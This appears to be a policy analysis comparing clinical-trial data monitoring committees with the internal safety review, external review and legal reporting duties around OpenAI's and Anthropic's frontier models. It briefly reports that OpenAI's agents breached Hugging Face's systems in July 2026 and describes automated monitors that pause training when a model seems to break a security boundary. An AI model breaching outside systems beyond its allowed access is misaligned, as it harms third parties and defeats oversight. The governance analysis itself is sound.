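| Date in 2021 | Source of the estimate | COVID-19 cases counted | Efficacy |
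|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | AstraZeneca's interim analysis | 141 | 79 percent |
| 22 March | The board's letter | Not given | 69 to 74 percent |
| 25 March | AstraZeneca's updated analysis | 190 | 76 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 68 to 82) |
| September | Final journal article | 203 | 74 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 65 to 81) |

The board was right that the company's first figure was too high, and it obtained a correction within three days. However, the company's two figures differ by only three percentage points, well within the statistical uncertainty, and the vaccine clearly worked on either estimate. The public quarrel may have damaged trust in the vaccine more than the original announcement would have.

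The committee could do so because it had seen the newer data and could recognise an outdated figure in a press release. It also reported to a government institute, which had appointed it and was free to speak publicly. If AstraZeneca alone had chosen the members and received their letters, the members would probably have had to persuade the company in private or break their promise of confidentiality.

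### Anthropic's outside readers

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust receives each of the company's Risk Reports after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, the trust can then, within some limits, have outsiders review all or part of the report, in public or in private. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, the trust is not the final authority at Anthropic because the founders and employees together can overrule it.

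Unless the trust requests a full external review, Anthropic must obtain one only if a Risk Report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version must leave out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The CEO, the RSO, the board and the trust can each declare that a report meets the second condition, so management cannot avoid a review simply by calling its redactions minor.

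Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, criticised these conditions as narrow when they first appeared in February 2026. They pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic partly addressed this in April by giving the trust the power to request a review. A report on models below the threshold can still go unreviewed if the trust doesn't request a review.

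Anthropic's conflict rules for external review bar the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to anyone at Anthropic, live with them or be in a romantic relationship with them. Anthropic wants reviewers with a reason to be candid, and considers a team unsuitable if its revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work for AI companies. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance would keep people with ties to a competitor of the trial's sponsor off a DMC, but Anthropic's minimum rules do not stop a reviewer from owning shares in another AI developer, which could be a reason to judge Anthropic too harshly.

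External reviewers should receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. The CEO and the RSO make their decision before the board receives the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the external review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this.

The reviewers assess the quality of the report's reasoning, list any important claims they dispute and recommend ways to reduce the risks. They also judge the redactions, including whether the missing material matters to their disagreements with the company. The public could then at least learn that a dispute depends on evidence Anthropic has withheld. DMC members rarely have as much freedom to speak as these reviewers, who must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they want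 without restriction by Anthropic, including complaints about how it treated them.

In practice Anthropic has kept more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the non-profit evaluator METR, discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic used the same right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

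Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR was still able to publish its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the research threshold by 15 July, a conclusion the company had not reached in August. The public therefore knows about the disagreement but cannot judge who was right.

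On 10 November, five days after METR published this view, Anthropic gave investors a more definite statement. It disclosed in an amended stock-market filing that it had determined it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important risks, which can include safety findings they have not published elsewhere.

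The filing also leaves unclear whether Anthropic's next Risk Report will need external review. The rule applies to a report that covers a highly capable model, but Anthropic based its determination that the threshold had been met on models it has not finished. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that this model does not appear to meet the threshold, though the company is uncertain. Anthropic could therefore argue that its next report covers no highly capable model and is exempt, which would be strange so soon after that determination.

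Anthropic's other outside recipient is the organisation that checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. It could find out, for example, whether the trust and the external reviewers received a Risk Report on time. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found similar problems. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques such as giving the model several attempts. An outside checker can establish much more easily that a test was late than that weak tests led to a wrong conclusion about risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result of the check.

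### What OpenAI publishes

No one outside OpenAI has to review the decisions of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The group may seek opinions from independent experts, but neither version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025) nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) gives these experts a right to publish their opinions or to learn what the SAG recommended.

OpenAI releases a public document, called a system card, with a new model. Under version 2, the company's public disclosures should cover the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked kind of capability and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model has reached a High threshold, they should also describe the safeguards. OpenAI may summarise or redact this information to protect safety or its intellectual property.

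OpenAI does not appear to have published any SAG recommendation in full, though some cards give the group's conclusion. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. According to the gpt-oss card, the SAG reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after OpenAI had tried to train it to do so. The card does not include how close the decision was or whether any member disagreed.

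Readers also can't always tell from a card whether management followed the group's advice. If the SAG recommended a release with three new safeguards and the CEO adopted only two, the card could describe those two accurately and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Readers would not know that the SAG had recommended a third.

For models covered by the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also writes a Safety and Security Model Report. Every six months, it considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Under the EU rules, it should also revise a report if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the European Union, oversees these risks there. Its directors are separate from management in California but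 belong to the same corporate group.

### Reports that the law requires

Some reports go to governments whether or not the developer chooses to publish anything. The main recipients are authorities in the EU and California, with New York to follow. The European duties in the table below come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

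| Recipient | What the developer sends | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Model Report | By the model's release, with a short extension in some cases | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force since August 2025 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Summary of risk assessments for models in internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | In force since January 2026 |
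| California Office of Emergency Services | Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Report of a safety incident | Within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Office receives the most detailed account. In a Model Report, the company has to justify accepting the remaining risks and explain how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders contributed to the decision. The report should also include any available reports from independent evaluators. The office receives this material without the redactions companies make for the public.

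California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires every developer of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident creates an immediate danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their risk assessments, and the part that outside evaluators played, in the transparency report they publish with each new frontier model. Only these larger developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. These summaries are particularly valuable because they cover models that the public may not know exist. But the state does not have to release them under its public records law, so only the company and a few officials might see a warning in one of them.

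New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time to report most incidents than California does. Williams and Freund think the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly what California and the EU expect to receive, so a developer may be able to reuse much of its analysis for several authorities.

Illinois's SB 315 is meant to bring in outside auditors. A regulator who reads a summary mostly depends on what the company chose to write, but an auditor who could open the underlying files might find an internal recommendation that the summary left out. This will help more if the auditor can see the reviewers' papers as well as the final decision.

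No duty in the table requires a developer to send the government its internal reviewers' unedited recommendation. The government receives the company's account of the risks after management has settled on it.

### Employees

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted Risk Report and, although they are not outsiders, they can object if the public version is misleading. If each of 200 readers had a 1 percent chance of noticing and reporting a serious misstatement, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. But colleagues do not act fully independently, since many will assume that somebody else has already complained. The policy also lets Anthropic choose which employees see the unredacted report.

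Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information. Employees can therefore compare the SAG's advice with what the company did. Anthropic automatically gives a much fuller document to more people, but its policy does not promise them the internal criticism that went to the CEO and the RSO.

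Both companies let employees report possible violations of their safety frameworks. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in early 2026 and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company promises protection from retaliation to people who report. If it confirms a violation that creates a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and may tell the public.

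SB 53 protects some employees who report safety concerns outside the company. It covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many evaluators. They can report to California's attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. In Europe, employees can report violations of the AI Act directly to the AI Office, which opened a confidential channel in November 2025. EU whistleblower protection has covered such reports since August 2026.

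### Who would hear of an override?

An override is a decision by management not to follow its reviewers' recommendation. In a drug trial, the committee and its statisticians would know about an override immediately, and the FDA could later find it in the minutes. A member who resigned in protest might alert the agency sooner, if the trial's charter followed the FDA's advice on reporting members' departures.

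At OpenAI, the members of the SAG would know of an override. The Safety and Security Committee could find out by asking for the relevant reports, but version 2 does not require management to notify it. An employee who requested a summary could also notice that a release did not match the recommendation. The AI Office might learn of the override from the Model Report's account of how the company reached its decision, if the company described the disagreement candidly.

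Anthropic differs because its CEO and RSO approve a Risk Report together. A CEO who went ahead without the RSO would break the policy, and any employee who knew could report it. More likely, both would approve a report despite serious objections from staff. The board and the trust would learn of the objections because they receive the internal criticism with the report, and the trust could then ask for an external review. But the policy does not require Anthropic to show the external reviewers that criticism, so they might have to find the same weakness themselves.

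A whistleblower at either company could report an override to the authorities, but SB 53 would not protect every such report. OpenAI's framework allows management to reject the SAG's advice, so a rejection is not in itself a violation. To be protected, an employee would need good reason to believe that the decision had created a specific and substantial danger. An employee who knew that management had rejected a recommendation, but had not seen the evidence behind it, might not be protected.

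## Do the recommendations bind the company?

Data monitoring committees (DMCs) and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only give advice. A drug company may legally continue a trial that its DMC wants to stop, and OpenAI's chief executive may release a model that the SAG considers unsafe. But a drug company that rejects its DMC's advice on safety can expect pressure from people who have binding powers, and AI developers face much less of this pressure.

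### Why sponsors usually follow a DMC

Under US regulations, a hospital's institutional review board can suspend research that has unexpectedly caused serious harm to patients. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which stops the sponsor from giving an experimental drug to patients. A data monitoring committee's recommendation to stop a trial would give either body a strong reason to act.

The sponsor also depends on doctors to run the trial. A doctor who learns that the monitors believe a drug is killing people could hardly justify enrolling more patients, and researchers are generally expected to tell participants about new findings that might change their minds about taking part. If the sponsor hid the recommendation, it would be deceiving the doctors running its trial.

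Rejecting the advice also increases the sponsor's legal liability. If a patient later dies, the family's lawyers can ask a court for the committee's letters and minutes. These would show what the company knew and when, so the company could no longer claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

The committee's members can resign, and the sponsor would then have to find replacements and explain the resignations to the FDA.

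These pressures are weaker when the committee thinks a treatment is useless but not harmful. In February 2017 the committee overseeing a trial of Argos Therapeutics' kidney cancer treatment recommended stopping the trial because the treatment was unlikely to extend patients' lives. Argos, a small company that depended heavily on the product, discussed the results with the FDA and continued the trial, but gave up on it the following year.

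No published survey appears to cover how often sponsors reject their committees' recommendations. A simple percentage would also be misleading, because most recommendations are to continue the trial as planned. A sponsor that accepted nine recommendations to continue and rejected one to stop would have followed 90 percent of its committee's advice.

### CONVINCE

A sponsor can also end a trial without its committee advising it to. In 2000, the drug company Pharmacia stopped a trial called CONVINCE about two years early for commercial reasons. The trial, which had 16,602 patients, was testing whether a slow-release form of the blood pressure drug verapamil was as good as two older drugs at preventing heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

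By then 364 patients on verapamil and 365 on the older drugs had suffered one of these events. The 95 percent confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.88 to 1.18, so verapamil might have lowered the risk by as much as 12 percent or raised it by as much as 18 percent. Despite the similar counts, the investigators could not conclude that the treatments were equivalent.

Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie condemned the decision in a 2003 *JAMA* editorial, *Stopping Medical Research to Save Money*, arguing that Pharmacia had broken a pact with its researchers and patients. The patients had accepted some risk and inconvenience to help answer a medical question, and the company then made that question much harder to answer.

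A DMC can't make a sponsor keep paying for a trial. Similarly, the SAG can ask for a long investigation of a model's abilities, but under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI's management is responsible for providing the resources. Management could therefore weaken a review by underfunding it, without rejecting any recommendation.

### What OpenAI's management can decide alone

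Some of the SAG's duties in version 2 sound like decisions. The group determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it. Together, these rules seem to prevent OpenAI from releasing a High model if the SAG finds its safeguards inadequate.

But OpenAI leaves all final decisions to management, which largely removes that protection. Management could disagree with the SAG, decide that the safeguards were good enough, and argue that it had followed the framework.

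Management can also decide before the SAG has given an opinion. OpenAI explains that the group must not be able to "filibuster," meaning block a decision by never finishing its review. This makes sense in an emergency, when the company may need to withdraw a dangerous model within hours. But OpenAI did not limit the rule to emergencies or to decisions that reduce risk, so management could use it to release a model before an unwelcome recommendation arrived.

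OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Version 2 does not require management to record why it rejected a recommendation, although the later *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to justify accepting a model's risks.

The SAG has had an advisory role since OpenAI created it in December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The framework at that time had a firmer rule about releases. OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk it had scored as "medium" or lower after safeguards, as its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* explained before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Someone still had to choose the score, but an outsider could check a release against this limit more easily than against version 2's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the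 risk.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more power than the SAG. OpenAI's board gave it authority over safety and security in a resolution of 15 September 2024, and the company said in its update for the Paris summit that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published after that update, does not mention this power and instead gives the board the power to reverse decisions.

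OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California are clearer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the SSC can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes the same power and also requires the foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the arrangement envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

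How active the SSC must be depends partly on the contract, which OpenAI had not published by September 2026. If the committee must approve each release, a model cannot go out until its members agree, but if it can only object, a release can go ahead whenever they are too slow or don't know enough to intervene. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that considered the restructuring a major loss for the public, noted that OpenAI had also not explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions.

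The distinction also matters for models that OpenAI uses internally. Both attorneys general refer specifically to halting releases, but a model can cause harm while the company is still training or testing it. The SSC's approval right may cover those activities, since California's memorandum applies it to the company's safety and security actions in general, but outsiders cannot be sure without seeing the contract.

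The SSC's decisions have legal backing that a DMC's advice lacks. If the company ignored an order to halt a release, the foundation could presumably enforce the contract, and it can remove the company's directors. California could take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

These remedies depend on people who may not want to use them. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, every director of the foundation except the SSC's chairman, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Those directors would have to enforce a safety decision against a company they also helped run. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The SSC's members are part-time, so they probably rely heavily on management to tell them when something is wrong.

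### If Anthropic's CEO and safety officer disagree

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026), the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports together. Anthropic does not say in the policy what happens if they disagree.

The most natural interpretation is that both must agree, so the RSO can block approval by refusing to sign. The RSO's listed duties support this reading, since they include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. The RSO also decides how to interpret the policy where it is unclear, and could use that authority to insist on a veto.

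A determined CEO might still get around the RSO. The policy does not protect the RSO from dismissal, so Anthropic could appoint a replacement willing to sign.

Refusing to approve a report might also have less effect than refusing to approve a model's release. Many models in a Risk Report are already in use, and the policy does not require Anthropic to withdraw them if either executive rejects the report.

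The policy also gives Anthropic some freedom to change its practices after a report is approved. The company must either keep them consistent with the safeguards the report describes or track and disclose noteworthy changes. Anthropic says it should try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk. A reviewer who approved a model because of a particular safeguard could still learn later that the company had weakened it.

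The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have a binding vote on a Risk Report only if the marginal-risk argument about competitors' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Even if the argument plays a smaller role, a report that describes the industry-wide risk as high must cover competitors, the benefits of continuing and the company's efforts to warn the public.

Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. Suppose a report claims that a model's safeguards would stop almost every attacker, and adds that criminals could use a competitor's model anyway. One reasonable test would be whether the report still justified going ahead without the second claim. If it did not, the board and the trust should have a vote. But the CEO and the RSO may sincerely think that the safeguards are enough by themselves, and so send the report to the board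 and the trust only for information.

The table below compares the formal powers of these bodies. The SAG entries are based on version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the SSC entries on the October 2025 agreements, and the Anthropic entries on version 3.4 of its policy.

| Body | Formal power | Can management go ahead without its agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| DMC | Recommends that a trial continue, change or stop | Yes, unless a regulator or review board intervenes |
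| SAG (OpenAI) | Makes findings and recommendations | Yes, and management can decide before the group does |
| SSC (OpenAI) | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Not after the committee orders a halt; otherwise it depends on an unpublished contract |
| RSO (Anthropic) | Approves Risk Reports and related plans with the CEO | Probably not, but no clause settles a disagreement |
| Board and LTBT (Anthropic) | Approve reports that depend heavily on marginal risk | Not in those cases; in others the policy does not require their approval |

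### Have they used these powers?

Of the AI bodies in the table, only the SSC appears to have a public record of delaying a model. Kolter testified about this on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data had delayed a model before the final review. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), journalists covering the trial, also reported that the committee had formally delayed models.

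Kolter spoke under oath, so his testimony is good evidence that the delays happened. The delays show that the SSC can affect a release, but not what would happen if management were determined to refuse. As far as the published accounts show, he did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. A two-day wait for missing test results would be much weaker evidence of the committee's power than a three-month delay of a major product.

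OpenAI has not published a case in which its management rejected the SAG's advice. There also seems to be no public record of Anthropic's RSO refusing to approve a Risk Report, or of its board or trust voting one down. Overrides could have happened without becoming public, because companies seldom have to publish their internal disagreements.

Suppose a developer makes 20 releases, and management has a 10 percent chance of overriding its reviewers at each one, for an average of two overrides. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding out about each override, the chance that they hear of none is (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)²⁰, or about 82 percent. If they have a 90 percent chance of finding out, it falls to about 15 percent. A record with no known overrides is therefore much stronger evidence that management follows its reviewers in an industry where regulators can read the minutes.

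A clean record may also mean that the reviewers have never seen a model they wanted to stop, or that they have learned what management will accept and recommend only that. In the second case, management could truthfully claim that it had always followed their advice, even though the advice was no longer independent.

Outsiders also cannot learn much about the SAG's influence from a pause alone, because management can order one whether or not its reviewers recommend it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some work on its model Astra after it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model.

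### The Deployment Safety Board disputes

Some of the best-known allegations of skipped safety reviews at OpenAI concern an earlier body, the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI and Microsoft set it up to review powerful models before either company released them. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that, in the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one.

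Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that OpenAI's directors found out from an employee. Microsoft at first denied to the *New York Times* that its tests in India had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that some had used an early version.

A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the model's launch and had misrepresented the legal department's position, according to a trial report on Sarkariforms. Former directors and an employee also said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes (Courthouse News' *AI safety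 gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*).

These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and Musk owned a competing AI company. An expert on non-profit governance testified that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described, but he assumed the description was accurate and had no evidence of his own. Even so, several people described similar problems spanning about a year.

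If the accounts are right, the Deployment Safety Board was weak because other people decided what it reviewed and what OpenAI's directors heard about it. Reviewers cannot use a veto if they do not know that a model is about to be released. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework improves on this by letting the SAG decide whether an ambiguous case needs review, but that would help only if someone at OpenAI recognised the case as ambiguous and told the SAG.

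### When breaking a framework is illegal

Developers' safety frameworks used to be voluntary promises. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where these duties begin.

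An early dispute under the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required. Version 2 of the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI widely uses such a model internally. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and thought the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

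The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called a possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company basically has to choose its own safety plan, be honest about it and not violate it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

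OpenAI's interpretation is plausible, because the framework discusses long-range autonomy next to the disputed rule. But the company had written the rule itself and interpreted it just as a new product was ready. An impartial reviewer might have reached the same conclusion, and outsiders would have had more reason to believe it.

Since May 2026 OpenAI has used the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain criticised it as a weakened version of the Preparedness Framework, because it does not make the SAG responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold or has adequate safeguards. The new framework also says only that OpenAI *may* seek input from outside experts.

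OpenAI designed the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet minimum legal requirements, and says in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic similarly deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Separating voluntary commitments from legal compliance is reasonable, because companies would probably make fewer ambitious promises if each one could lead to a fine. But it leaves many of the more detailed rules about reviewers in documents that are harder for the state to enforce.

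Even if SB 53 fully covered the Preparedness Framework, it would not make the SAG's recommendations binding. The law requires a company to follow its framework, and OpenAI commits only to having management make the final decision, informed by the group's advice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to this same arrangement for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

The ban on misleading statements could still restrain management. If OpenAI claimed that the SAG had approved a release when the group had objected, the attorney general might have a case. But management could avoid that risk by not mentioning the group's opinion.

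The European Union has stronger penalties. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power closer to the FDA's clinical hold. The Commission can therefore act on the danger itself, but these powers do not require a company to follow its own reviewers' recommendations.

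OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and the policies of individual companies. OpenAI could already do more under existing law. If its SB 53 framework stated that no model could be released without the SAG's approval, the attorney general could penalise the company for releasing a model that the group had rejected, at least until OpenAI amended the framework.

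## Is review tied to a calendar or to release dates?

Members of a data monitoring committee (DMC) usually know before the first patient enrols when they will examine the results. An AI developer often begins a review because it wants to release a model, and a delay would cost the company most at that point.

### Planned looks at a trial

A trial's planners can schedule interim analyses by date or by the amount of data. Dates suit safety monitoring, because patients keep taking the drug however slowly the results come in. ILLUMINATE's board counted deaths every month. To judge whether a drug works, planners more often wait for a set share of the expected events, because a trial that enrols patients slowly may have very few heart attacks to analyse after a year. The LIGHT trial's first interim analysis was due after about a quarter of its planned 378 events.

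Fixing the schedule in advance stops anyone from choosing to analyze the data when the results look good. The difference between a trial's two arms fluctuates as data arrive, so someone who could call for an analysis whenever the drug was ahead would eventually find a benefit that wasn't real. Outsiders also cannot infer from a regular meeting that the committee has seen a problem.

Even on a fixed schedule, testing the data five times at the 5 percent level carries the 14 percent risk of a false alarm mentioned earlier. Across five separate trials, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The risk is lower within one trial because each test includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

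In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a way to keep the total risk at 5 percent. Their boundary requires overwhelming evidence at the first look and less at each later one. Suppose a trial with two equal groups will end after 200 deaths, and the committee looks after every 40. The table shows roughly how unequal the deaths would have to be at each look to cross the boundary. The p-value is the chance that a useless drug would produce a gap at least that large.

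| Deaths so far | Split that passes an ordinary 5 percent test | Split that crosses the O'Brien-Fleming boundary | P-value at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 35 to 5 | 0.0005 percent |
| 80 | 49 to 31 | 55 to 25 | 0.13 percent |
| 120 | 71 to 49 | 75 to 45 | 0.84 percent |
| 160 | 93 to 67 | 95 to 65 | 2.3 percent |
| 200 | 114 to 86 | 115 to 85 | 4.1 percent |

The boundary is a gap of 30 deaths between the groups at every look. The formula 2.04 × √200 gives about 29, which rounds up to 30 because an even number of deaths cannot split with an odd gap. A gap of 30 is extraordinary among 40 deaths and much less so among 200. A single test at the end would use 1.96 instead of 2.04, so taking five looks makes the final boundary stricter by only one death per group.

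Planners often set a looser limit for harm so that patients do not die while the committee waits for near certainty. ILLUMINATE's board acted on a gap of 31 deaths, about a third of the way through the planned follow-up. At that rate, the full trial would have had around 400 deaths. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary for 400 deaths is a gap of about 41, so under that boundary the board would have had to let the trial continue.

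A committee can also call an unscheduled meeting. In the blood substitute trial, the statisticians alerted the committee to extra deaths before the first planned analysis. Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed in 1983 how a committee can add or move an analysis and keep the total risk of a false alarm within 5 percent, by using up part of that risk at each analysis. The method strictly requires that the timing not depend on the results, and a meeting about unexpected deaths breaks that condition. Committees accept the extra risk of a false alarm because the alternative is to ignore a possible danger until the next scheduled date.

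### What starts a review at OpenAI

AI developers cannot time reviews by the share of expected deaths that have occurred, as clinical trials can, but they can measure how far a model has advanced. One common measure is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), used both effective compute and a calendar. The company was to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Its Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, was to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), management and the board.

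The team could also ask for a faster review if a severe risk developed quickly. In one of the framework's invented examples, which involves no planned release, the team discovers a better way to prompt a model and forecasts that a system still in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The SAG and the CEO agree, and OpenAI stops training the system until it has adequate protections.

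Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, made a planned deployment the usual starting point for review. OpenAI said it could now improve models with less new training and was releasing them more often. It wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still worked.

Version 2 also covers some agents that only employees use, so a release is not the only trigger for review. Even a small update needs review if it proves unexpectedly capable. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before it is released, it selects a checkpoint from partway through training for review. But if OpenAI fails to foresee the danger, a model could finish training before the SAG receives a report on it.

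OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, brought back a calendar in a limited form. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
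- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

The first exception is reasonable if a model's danger depends only on the model. But people keep finding better ways to draw out what a model can do, so an unchanged model can look more dangerous six months later. The EU rule partly covers this by requiring an update when the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Under the second exception, a release date replaces the scheduled update date. This avoids two reports in quick succession, but the framework sets no new date for the update if the release slips.

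In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The danger came from OpenAI's own research environment, which a review of release plans might never examine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. It also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment.

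On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI also required a review before employees could use a model, which lets reviewers examine it before the company has a product to sell. Researchers may still be impatient to use the model, but they are probably easier to refuse than customers expecting a launch.

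Some dangers cannot wait for a review meeting. Under the August rules, automated detectors monitor the most capable models during training and tests that involve tools, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have broken through a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The torcetrapib monitors took longer, reaching Pfizer within a day, because they had to judge whether a drug was killing people, which takes longer to work out than whether a program has connected to an unauthorized computer.

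### Anthropic's calendar

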